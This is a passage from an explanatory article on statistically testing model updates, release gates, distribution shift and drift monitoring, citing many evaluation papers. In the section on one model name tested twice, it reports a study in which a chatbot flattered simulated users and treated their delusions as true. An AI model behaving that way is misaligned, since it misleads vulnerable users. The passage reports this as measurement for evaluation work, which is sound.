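Nearly any update will pass a test for a significant drop if the test uses few enough cases. Suppose the company had tested only 100 cases and found four negative flips and two gains. The score would have fallen by two points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.34. A release note could truthfully report no significant drop, even though the data would also be compatible with a loss of almost seven points.

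An equivalence test requires evidence that nothing important changed. The team first sets an equivalence bound, the size below which a difference is too small to matter. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss as large as the bound and one to rule out a gain as large. The versions count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between a loss and a gain of that size. A team that would welcome a gain needs only the first test.

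For the customer-service model, the 90% interval for the loss runs from 0.5 to 3.1 points. The versions are therefore equivalent under a bound of four points, even though the drop is significant, but the company cannot claim equivalence under a bound of two. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, gives a real example of significant differences within the bound. McNemar's test found a difference between the languages for four of 12 models, but no difference exceeded 4.8 points and all were within the chosen bound of ten. A bound that wide may suit a comparison of puzzle difficulty, but a release test that used it could pass a model that fails nearly 100 more cases in every 1,000.

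Claims that a compressed model is equivalent to its original are common. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined the evidence for them using 1,707 public comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. Among newer releases from a single vendor, 17% of the comparisons were large enough and close enough to show equivalence within two points, 6% showed a significant difference, and the other 78% were inconclusive. Among older models compressed by volunteers, 69% were inconclusive. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

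Singh also audited 16 published claims that compression had done negligible harm. None came with a bound stated in advance or with the individual answers needed to check the claim. Some of the compressed models may well be as good as the originals, but readers can't tell from the evidence provided.

The number of cases needed depends on how often the two versions disagree, not on how hard the questions are. For a bound of two points, Singh calculates 2,164 questions for the general-knowledge exam MMLU but 749 for the harder GPQA, because compression typically changes fewer verdicts on GPQA. Singh's formula allows for failure at only one of the two limits, so these counts give about 60% power instead of the intended 80%. Correcting the formula raises them to about 3,000 and 1,040. With the corrected formula, the customer-service company would need about 1,300 cases for a two-point bound and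 5,300 for a one-point bound, even if the versions were truly equal.

### Comparing many models or slices

A test at the 5% significance level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) gives the example of four equally good models, which form six pairs. If the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. In a simulation it was 19%, because pairs that share a model tend to give related results.

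The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It brought the simulated rate down to 4%. Holm's correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. When Mandujano Reyes compared six real models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards.

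In the paper on *evalci*, a software library for statistical tests, Chandrahas (2026) reanalyzed a public table of nine models' MMLU scores. After Holm's correction for comparing all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points on 14,042 questions, and each would have been significant at the 5% level without the correction. One of them separated the top two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because only total scores were public, and a paired test would probably have shown some of these gaps to be significant.

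Testing slices separately causes the same problem within a single release. If a company tests 20 independent slices of an unchanged model, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Correcting for multiple tests lowers that chance but makes small slices nearly useless as automatic checks. Even without correction, a slice can fail the exact one-sided test only if at least five cases changed, because four fair coin tosses all come up heads 6.3% of the time, which is above the 5% threshold. With a Bonferroni correction for ten slices, the minimum is eight changed cases, all of them negative flips. At the example's rate of change, a slice of 50 Portuguese messages would have about three changed cases.

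A company can choose a few important slices in advance, give each enough test cases, and correct for multiple comparisons only among those. It can still search the other slices for clusters of negative flips, but it should confirm any pattern on new cases before treating it as a regression.

### Has this particular case changed?

A significant drop on the suite does not show which of the 40 negative flips are real. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, adapts a method that clinical psychologists use to judge whether an individual patient has changed by more than the error of the questionnaire. Each benchmark question takes the place of a patient, and repeated runs take the place of repeated measurements. The Reliable Change Index for a case is

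RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S_diff,

where p is the share of runs in which a version gets the case right. To find S_diff, Cacioli first estimates each version's measurement error:

measurement error = (standard deviation of p across cases) × √(1 − r).

The reliability, r, comes from splitting the runs in half at random and measuring how well the two halves agree. S_diff is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

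Cacioli tested two updates of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to 3, on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with ten runs per question. Qwen's accuracy rose 2.8 points to 47.7%. It did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, typically by nine answers in ten. It improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law. Llama's accuracy rose 1.6 points overall but fell in physics. The paper gives two inconsistent totals for Llama's reliable changes, 426 and 591.

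For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared the index with single runs at temperature zero. Of the 329 questions that changed in the single runs, a quarter showed no reliable change by the index. Of the 425 questions that changed reliably by the index, 42% showed no change in the single runs.

But the index is too lenient for uncertain cases because it applies one average error to every case. Most questions in the Qwen comparison were answered correctly every time or never, which made S_diff small, so a difference of two answers in ten was enough to count as reliable. On a question that both versions get right half the time, their scores would differ by at least that much in about 50% of comparisons by chance. An exact test on the two counts is stricter. If the old version got a case right nine times in ten, the new version would have to get it right no more than four times in ten for the difference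 to count as reliable. Cacioli's shuffling test does not solve this problem, because randomly swapping the version labels changes the direction of each difference but not its size.

The general approach is still useful for following up on flips. The customer-service company could rerun its 62 changed cases ten times on each version, for a total of 1,240 runs. It should leave out the original runs, since it picked these cases because those runs differed.

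### A release gate as a procedure

Some release gates use fixed limits. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, a build is released if every measure meets its target, goes to engineers if one narrowly misses, and fails if one falls far short, for example below 70% of its target. Like *Alteron*'s threshold, these limits stay the same regardless of the number of test cases.

*AgentAssay* (2026) adds an "inconclusive" verdict based on a confidence interval. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and passes 90% of its runs. After 100 runs, the interval is 82.6% to 94.6%, which includes 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. After 200 runs with the same pass rate, the lower end is 85.3%, so the agent passes.

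*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) describes a gate that an IT consulting firm uses for systems that answer questions from a client's documents. The gate calculates the probability that the new version is worse by more than three points. It blocks the release if that probability reaches 80% and sends it for review if it reaches 50%. It never automatically approves a release when evidence is missing. For the customer-service model, the probability is roughly 25%, so this statistical check would let the update through.

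In simulations where the new version was worse, the gate still approved it 22% to 35% of the time, compared with 29% to 42% for a simpler rule. The gate's default settings probably contribute, because they send a version to review only when a loss of over three points is more likely than not. A company that wants proof of safety would instead approve a version only when such a loss is unlikely.

The following procedure does that, using the tests described above:

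1. Before the run, write down the equivalence bound, the few slices that can block a release, and any failure that should stop it after one confirmed case, such as paying the wrong customer.
2. Estimate the share of changed cases from an earlier update and calculate how many cases the bound requires. If the suite is too small, add cases or repeat the runs.
3. Run both versions on the same cases with the same harness, judge, settings and scoring code. In one of Singh's tests, changing only the rule that extracts the answer from the model's text moved a score from 23% to 57%.
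4. Hold the release if anyone confirms a failure on the forbidden list.
5. Calculate the 90% confidence interval for the loss, using clustered errors if cases are related. The version passes if the whole interval is below the bound and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.
6. Test the chosen slices with the exact one-sided test and Holm's correction, and hold the release if any fails.
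7. If the result is inconclusive, run one further batch of a size fixed in advance. Stopping as soon as the numbers look good would raise the error rate. If the result is still unclear, give a person the interval and the list of negative flips, and let them decide.
8. Store every verdict, including those for versions that did not ship.

With a bound of two points, the result for the customer-service update is inconclusive at step 5, because the loss could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.1 points. More testing may not help. If the true loss is 1.8 points, the company would need about 95,000 cases to have an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below two. It would do better to read the 40 negative flips and weigh them against the new version's benefits, such as lower cost.

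Teams that use a significance test as an alarm also have to choose its threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more regressions. For a suite of 1,000 cases with 6.2% of verdicts changing, a one-sided test performs approximately as follows:

| False alarms when nothing is worse | Chance of catching a one-point loss | Chance of catching a two-point loss |
|---|---|---|
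| 1% | 15% | 58% |
| 5% | 35% | 82% |
| 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 67% | 96% |

With four times as many cases, the suite would catch one-point losses as often as it now catches two-point losses, with no more false alarms. With the current suite, the right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose 100 updates include ten with a two-point loss and 90 with no change. At the 5% threshold, the company would catch about eight of the ten and investigate four or five harmless updates. If an investigation takes an engineer an hour and a missed regression means weeks of wrong refunds, a 10% or 20% threshold makes more sense.

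Requiring a version to pass every one of many tests can also reject too many good versions. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) models a team choosing among training checkpoints, with 100 bad checkpoints for every good one. Each test passes a bad checkpoint 30% of the time and fails a good one 5% of the time. The team wants 99% of the checkpoints it approves to be good. With 20 independent tests, requiring a checkpoint to pass at least 15 meets this target and keeps nearly all the good checkpoints, whereas requiring it to pass all 20 keeps only 36% of them.

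Tests are much less useful when they tend to make the same mistakes. If a checkpoint must pass every test, eight independent tests are enough to reach the 99% target. With a correlation of 0.3 between the tests' underlying scores, the team needs 74 tests. With a correlation of 0.5, it needs 5,182 and rejects over 90% of the good checkpoints. These figures come from a mathematical model, and few product updates face odds as bad as 100 to one, but they suggest that a company gains more from a test that can catch a different kind of fault than from another version of one it already has. Pollanen excludes mandatory requirements from the counting rule, so a model that pays the wrong customer cannot make up for it by passing the other 19 tests.

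## Testing for changes in the data

A release gate compares two versions on the same stored cases, so it cannot show how well either will perform when customers start sending different requests. To find out, a team also has to compare sets of data.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input, such as a customer's message, and y its correct label. Researchers classify distribution shifts by which part of the relationship between x and y changes:

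- In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not. For example, the customer-service company opens in Portugal and receives more messages in Portuguese.
- In label shift, the frequency of the labels changes, but inputs with a given label look the same as before. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give the example of flu, which becomes more or less common with the season.
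- In concept drift, the inputs stay the same but their correct labels change. If the company shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, a request made on day 45 no longer deserves a refund.

### When a change in traffic looks like a regression

Suppose the customer-service model is right on 95% of English messages and 70% of Portuguese ones. When 90% of messages are in English, its overall accuracy is

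0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 70% = 92.5%.

If the Portuguese share rises to 40%, overall accuracy falls to

0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 70% = 85.0%.

The model is the same and handles each language as well as before, but its average accuracy has dropped by 7.5 points. The company can test whether the mix of languages caused the drop by recalculating the average from each language's new accuracy and its old share of traffic. If the result is still 92.5%, the change in the mix explains the drop. If accuracy also fell within a language, the cause may be harder requests, a changed policy or a worse model.

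If the company also released an update that month, it needs four measurements to separate the two causes. In this example, the new version is right on 94% of English messages and 76% of Portuguese ones.

| | Last month's requests | This month's requests | Effect of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 92.5% | 85.0% | −7.5 |
| New version | 92.2% | 86.8% | −5.4 |
| Effect of the update | −0.3 | +1.8 | |

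Comparing the old version's score last month with the new version's score this month would show a fall of 5.7 points. The company might then withdraw the update, even though it helped on this month's requests.

Both versions answer the same requests within each month, so the team can compare them with the paired tests described earlier. Comparisons between the two months are noisier because the requests differ. With 1,000 requests from each month, the old version's 7.5-point fall has a standard error of 1.4 points. The team must also judge both months by the same rules, so if the refund policy changes, it should relabel the older cases.

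### Testing for shifts before release

Before releasing a model, a team can test it on data chosen to resemble conditions it may meet later, for example by corrupting ordinary inputs. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artifacts to a standard set of photographs. For years it was the usual test of whether image classifiers could handle unfamiliar pictures.

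ImageNet-C, a benchmark of distorted photographs, no longer tests how models trained on images from across the web handle unfamiliar distortions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found similar blurred and compressed pictures in a large web dataset, so a high score may only mean that a model saw such pictures in training. The paper introduces a replacement benchmark with six distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs. Scores for nine web-trained models varied far more on LAION-C than on older benchmarks, with a standard deviation of about 27 points against about 10. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people tested in a laboratory.

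Product teams have less reason to care whether a corruption is unfamiliar to the model. If customers send blurry photographs of damaged goods, the company needs to test on blurry photographs, even if the model has seen many before. LAION-C's artificial distortions are more useful for comparing models' general robustness.

Testers can also hold out a whole site or period for testing. A random split puts cases from every hospital and every month into both the training and test sets, so the test set is unusually similar to the training data. WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, helped establish this. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) cites it as evidence that models validated on random splits can do much worse when the data shift.

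A team can also simulate a shift by resampling its stored cases, for instance so that 40% are in Portuguese. Resampling takes little effort, but it cannot add kinds of request that are missing from the stored cases.

Teams need to repeat these tests whenever they retrain a model, because one model passing is only weak evidence that the next one trained the same way will pass. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that training runs differing only in their random seed can produce models with nearly equal scores on ordinary test data but quite different scores when the data shifts. They called this underspecification, because the training data and the usual test do not determine which of these models a team will get.

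### Reproducing a shift that has already happened

All these tests require someone to guess in advance how the data will change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that takes changes observed in live data and reproduces them in older cases with known labels. The method estimates how well the model is performing now and how much each possible repair would help.

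Recorded data can change because the population has changed or because the pipeline that records it has a fault. Suppose a music service predicts which subscribers will leave, and recorded listening suddenly falls. Subscribers may be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or a failed database join may have replaced some listening counts with zeros, even though the subscribers' behavior hasn't changed. The recorded data can look the same in both cases.

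Existing methods usually assume that a change in the data has one cause. Importance weighting gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new inputs, which suits a change in the population. Optimal transport matches new inputs to old cases and keeps the old labels, which suits a recording fault. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured how far each method's estimate was from the true F1. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is lower when a model misses departures or falsely predicts them.

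| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behavior | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only for the cause it assumed. When both causes were present, both methods did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

The new method combines the two kinds of correction:

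1. Take a batch of older cases with known labels and a batch of recent cases without them.
2. Use the pipeline's own records, such as failed joins, the age of stored data and software versions, to find which steps have changed.
3. Reproduce those faults in the older cases. If age is now missing for 60% of customers, delete it at that rate and fill the gaps as the live pipeline does.
4. Reweight the older cases to match the recent ones, using only features that the faults did not affect.
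5. Run the model on the altered cases and score it against the known labels. The weighted score is the estimate of current performance.
6. Repeat the test with one fault repaired. The difference in score is the estimated benefit of that repair.

The experiments used natural differences between populations and deliberately introduced pipeline faults. When values were missing from the subscription data, the average error in estimated accuracy was 13.5 points if the tester assumed no change, 4.9 with importance weighting and 3.0 with the new method. Across 12 datasets from TableShift, a later benchmark of shifts in tabular data, the corresponding errors were 3.4, 2.6 and 1.7 points. On a loan dataset with missing values, however, assuming no change gave the smallest error in estimated F1.

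A 12-week simulation with five planted faults showed how the estimates could guide repairs. In week 6, a failed join affected many subscribers, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a faulty payment category would have helped most. In week 12, restoring out-of-date listening records would have lowered F1.

The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause, but it could be concept drift, because the reweighting assumes that subscribers with the same recorded features are as likely to leave as before.

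The main experiments also assumed that engineers had correctly identified every fault. With four simultaneous faults, the estimates got worse as more of them went unidentified. Nobody has yet tested the method on real incidents. All the evidence comes from tabular data, so it does not show whether the method would work for free-form conversations.

### Alarms on incoming data

Many teams monitor live inputs with a two-sample test, which checks whether two batches of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two batches. If 50% of last month's messages and 62% of this month's are under 100 characters, the gap at that point is 0.12. The population stability index (PSI) sorts values into bins and computes

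PSI = sum over bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

A common rule raises an alarm when PSI exceeds 0.2, regardless of batch size. Raj Shekhar Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested this rule on census data with 14 features and no real shift. It raised an alarm on all 30 simulated days with 50 cases a day, on 29 with 100 cases, on 12 with 150 and on fewer than two with 200. Small batches fill the bins unevenly by chance, which raises PSI. With ten bins and 50 cases, an unchanged feature has an average PSI of about 0.18, just below the 0.2 limit.

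Some detectors miss real changes instead. In the same experiments, a method called maximum mean discrepancy raised few false alarms but almost never detected the change when the researcher added up to 20 years to people's ages. Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms, but the paper's tables show identical counts with and without it.

With very large batches, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects changes so small that they will rarely matter to customers. If each batch contains 100,000 cases, a maximum gap of only 0.007 between their cumulative distributions is statistically significant at the 5% level.

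Even a large shift may do no harm. The model may barely use the feature that changed, or the new requests may be easier than the old ones. If the Portuguese share fell from 10% to 2%, an alarm would be correct, but overall accuracy would rise to 94.5%. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (Vaquet and Hinder, 2026) cites an evaluation of real datasets in which shifts increased models' errors only slightly.

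Accuracy can also fall without triggering an alarm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that input monitoring gives no signal when only the relation between inputs and labels changes. With the shorter return period, for example, customers may send the same messages as before while many of the model's old answers become wrong. Testing features one at a time can also miss a change in how they combine. For example, the share of messages in Portuguese and the share that are refund requests could both stay constant while far more of the Portuguese messages become refund requests.

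### Estimating accuracy without labels

Input tests do not measure accuracy, and correct labels may arrive months late, as with loan defaults. Several methods therefore estimate current accuracy from unlabeled data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simple one based on the model's confidence. If the model is right on 80% of labeled cases, the tester finds the confidence level that 80% of those cases exceed. If 72% of new cases exceed that level, the estimated accuracy on them is 72%.

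Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work for every kind of shift. Suppose a model accepts damage claims with a photograph and rejects those without one. Last month, half the claims had photographs. 90% of the claims with photographs were valid and 70% of those without were invalid, so the model was right 80% of the time. This month, 70% of claims have photographs.

If a photograph is as good a sign of a valid claim as before, this is covariate shift, and accuracy is now

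0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 70% = 84%.

But valid claims may simply have become more common, while customers with valid and invalid claims attach photographs as often as before. Under this label shift, valid claims must have risen from 60% to 92% of the total. The model accepts 75% of valid claims and rejects 87.5% of invalid ones, so its accuracy is

0.92 × 75% + 0.08 × 87.5% = 76%.

Unlabeled data can be the same whether the model got better or worse, so the tester has to assume a type of shift. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows inputs and labels to change together, but only under an assumption called sparse joint shift.

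The estimates can be useful when the assumption is roughly right. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called PAPE, which trains a second model to distinguish old inputs from new ones and uses the result to give more weight to old labeled cases that resemble the new data. PAPE then uses those weights to recalibrate the original model's confidence, and estimates accuracy from the recalibrated confidence.

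They tested PAPE on 959 combinations of classifier and US census data, in batches of 2,000 people, and measured its error in standard errors.

| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy (standard errors) |
|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 |
| Confidence threshold (Garg and colleagues) | 1.58 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 |
| PAPE | 0.97 |

If accuracy had been stable, assuming no change would have given an error of about 0.8. PAPE therefore removed most of the avoidable error, though it was only slightly better than importance weighting. Most of PAPE's developers work for NannyML, a company that sells monitoring software. The confidence threshold barely helped here, although in tests by Garg and colleagues it had estimated accuracy two to four times better than earlier methods. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues,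 2025) also found that the best method depends heavily on the case.

PAPE fails under concept drift and works best with few features. It also needs a confidence score for each prediction, which many language-model products don't provide. Teams testing these products often use a judge model instead and correct its verdicts with a small labeled sample. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), some of these corrections fail when the share of correct answers changes.

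Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. When 90% of answers are good, 98% of the answers it accepts are good, as are 36% of those it rejects. If the share of good answers falls to 70%, a team that still uses those two figures will estimate it at 81%. The safer correction uses the judge's acceptance rates for good and bad answers, which need not change when the model gets worse:

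share of good answers = (share accepted − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20).

The judge now accepts 72.5% of answers, so this formula gives the correct figure of 70%. The formula still fails if the judge is less accurate on the new answers.

### Labeling a small sample

Testing the model on a random sample of recent cases with correct labels requires no assumption about the type of shift. If the customer-service company had people check 200 of this month's requests, chosen at random, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting the fall in accuracy from 92.5% to 85.0%, given a baseline of 1,000 cases. Checking only the cases on which the model is least confident finds more errors, but makes accuracy look worse than it is.

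Dolin and colleagues argue that medical AI needs regular tests of this kind. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring them after release. Clinicians often do the existing checks by hand and at irregular intervals. An average score can also hide harm to a particular group of patients.

Dolin and colleagues propose first testing whether the data have changed. If they have, a second test checks whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a tolerance that the hospital sets in advance. They also propose searching for the groups of patients most affected, so that staff can collect labels for them and recalibrate the model. They prefer this to letting a model learn continuously from new cases, because continuous learning needs frequent labels and leaves no fixed version to audit. Their proposal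 covers models that predict or diagnose, not language models.

Keeping the two questions separate is sensible because many shifts are harmless. The weakness is that the performance test treats the model as acceptable unless the data show otherwise. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the tolerance is five points, and the hospital has 1,000 labeled cases from before release but only 100 from after it. At the 5% significance level, the test would detect that the loss exceeds the tolerance only about a third of the time. An equivalence test would be safer for a high-stakes system because it requires evidence that any loss is within the tolerance. A hospital should also label some cases on a fixed schedule, because concept drift can occur without a change in the inputs that would prompt a performance test.

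### Data checks and model tests in one pipeline

Ahmed's CTML framework runs data checks and model tests together. It looks for missing or invalid values, compares each feature's distribution with a baseline, measures the model's accuracy and robustness, and times each step of the pipeline. A failed check can alert engineers, start retraining or restore an earlier version.

Ahmed tested CTML on 10,000 synthetic sensor readings from industrial machines, about 15% of them labeled as equipment failures. In one copy of the data, Ahmed raised the average temperature by 10°C and added a constant error to another sensor's readings. CTML flagged both features, and the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%. In another copy, about 10% of the values for temperature and vibration were missing, and CTML reported that this exceeded the 5% limit. CTML also measured how long predictions took, and preprocessing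 accounted for nearly 75% of that time.

The case study shows that the parts can run together and catch large, deliberate faults. Because the only shift tested was large and harmful, the study does not show how often CTML would raise a false alarm or whether it could distinguish a harmful shift from a harmless one. The pass mark of 85% accuracy is also too low, because about 85% of the readings are not failures and a model that always predicted "no failure" would reach it.

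Some of the printed results don't match the described data either. For pressure, CTML reports no drift, based on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of 0.042 and a p-value of 0.234. With 10,000 readings in each dataset, that gap would give a p-value of about 0.00000004, and CTML should have flagged drift.

After finding the two shifted features, CTML recommended retraining the model. Retraining could be right if the machines really were running hotter. If a sensor was faulty, engineers should repair it instead, because a model retrained on false readings could fail once the sensor worked properly again.

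### Deciding when to intervene

Retraining after every alarm can also make a model worse. Vaquet and Hinder simulated 500 data streams of each of four types. Each stream had 1,000 cases and one sudden change in the relation between inputs and labels. Their models learned continuously and started again from scratch after each alarm. Resetting clearly helped when the change was severe, but when it was mild, streams with a correct alarm had higher error than streams where the detector missed the change. More false alarms were associated with higher error in 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and detector. A gentler update than a full reset might do less harm.

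Rahman and Tabassum compared maintenance policies on 1.35 million loans, using yearly test periods from 2010 to 2018. They assumed that retraining costs five units and recalibration, which adjusts only the model's reported probabilities, costs one. Their selective policy called for action only when the inputs had shifted enough, and the response depended on the model's recent performance. In the table, AUC is the probability that the model ranks a borrower who defaults as riskier than one who repays. Volatility is the average yearly change in AUC plus the average yearly change in calibration error.

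| Policy | Average AUC | Volatility | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Act selectively | 0.641 | 0.029 | 12 |

Rahman and Tabassum report that the selective policy retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice, at a total cost of 12. Those actions add up to 7 at the stated cost of each, and the paper does not explain the other 5. By the reported total, the policy cost 73% less than yearly retraining, and it kept more than half of the gain in AUC. Yearly recalibration reduced the average calibration error but made performance less steady, perhaps because each adjustment partly fitted noise in a single year's data.

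The claim that selective action gives steadier performance is weakly supported. The selective policy and yearly retraining differ in volatility by only 0.002, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Volatility also counts improvements as instability, so a model that stayed equally bad every year would get a perfect score. When Rahman and Tabassum counted only the years when performance fell, yearly retraining did better.

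The cost saving is larger, but the policy's thresholds were chosen using the same nine years of data on which it was tested, which a lender in 2010 could not have done. A fairer test would set the thresholds on the early years and measure cost and AUC on the later ones. A lender would also need to replace the assumed costs with its own, including the money lost on bad loans when the model's AUC is 0.02 lower.

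## Changes after release and the regressions that tests missed

Monitoring incoming data helps only if the team knows which version of the model is running, and a company that uses a provider's model may not know. Sometimes even the provider's management has not approved a change. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X three times. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of these incidents were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

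Providers know what they have changed, but they have still released regressions that their own tests missed.

### Two versions of GPT-4

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions on eight tasks. OpenAI offered these versions as separate, dated snapshots, so the study measures how much an update can change a model's answers but isn't evidence that OpenAI updated a model secretly.

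| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Code that runs exactly as returned and passes the tests | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| The same code with extra text removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

The losses in the second row came from formatting. The June versions put quotation marks around their code, so it could not be run directly. With those marks removed, GPT-4 solved 26 of the 50 problems in March and 35 in June, which is only borderline evidence that its code improved. Formatting could also make an update look better than it was. In a question-answering agent, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the agent's software could not read the March version's replies.

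In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor criticized the first version of the paper for testing only prime numbers. Since the right answer was always "yes", a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They concluded that all four models were guessing.

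The figures in the table come from a revised version of the paper, which uses 500 primes and 500 composites and still shows a large fall. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have such a factor. The March version could identify 16,450 as composite because it is even. It may have classified easy composites correctly and guessed on hard ones, while the June version classified almost every number as composite and so scored about 50%.

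Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, meaning what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behavior, meaning what it does with a particular one. They found evidence of changed behavior but not of lost capability. They acknowledge that both can affect users in much the same way. If a company sends the model's code straight to another program, the quotation marks around the code will cause failures even if the code itself is better. A regression test of a deployed system should therefore use the product's own prompt and software.

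Chen and colleagues also measured some of the random variation in answers. On 1,506 opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so randomness explains only a small part of the difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls these repeat runs the closest published counterpart to its own null test, a comparison in which nothing has changed. It also notes that Chen and colleagues' study and several later ones do not state how small a change they could have detected.

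### One name, tested twice

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared results from August and October 2025 for a single model name, "gpt-5-chat-latest". The name is designed to point to whichever version of GPT-5 is currently used in ChatGPT.

Each test consisted of 14 conversations of 20 turns. A second language model played a trusting user drawn to conspiracy theories, pseudoscience or delusions. A judge model recorded good behavior, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and bad behavior, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. Bad behavior outweighed good by about ten to one in August, but in October the ratio was roughly reversed.

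The August results came from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark, so differences in how the two teams ran the test could have contributed to the reversal. However, the equivalent name for GPT-4o gave similar results on both dates, so a change in the GPT-5 model is the likelier explanation. The size of the reversal is less certain, because research assistants who graded the October conversations found only 2.6 times as much good behavior as bad, and nobody graded the August conversations by hand.

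The same study found that a model can score differently when tested through its API, the interface that programs use, than in the public product. GPT-4o's score for bad behavior was 12.7 per turn through the API and 7.4 in ChatGPT. OpenAI offers the API model names used in the study so that developers can evaluate the models in ChatGPT, but the API and ChatGPT may differ in their system prompts, filters or tools, which would make them separate versions.

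### Checking a hosted model from outside

A customer who cannot see the version can still collect outputs on two dates and test whether they plausibly come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a two-sample test for this purpose:

1. On the first date, collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts.
2. On the second date, collect the same number of answers to the same prompts.
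3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Calculate

   discrepancy = average match between old answers + average match between new answers − 2 × average match between an old and a new answer.

5. Shuffle the answers between the two dates many times and recalculate. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a discrepancy as large as the real one, conclude that the model has changed.

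For example, suppose two old answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two new answers also match at 12, but an old and a new answer match at only 9. The discrepancy is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If nothing had changed, it would be close to zero.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had compressed or watermarked (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). With ten answers per prompt, the test's median power was 77.4%. It could also detect fine-tuning when the prompts were unrelated to the training data. After a model was fine-tuned on one pass through 1,000 programming examples, the test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time.

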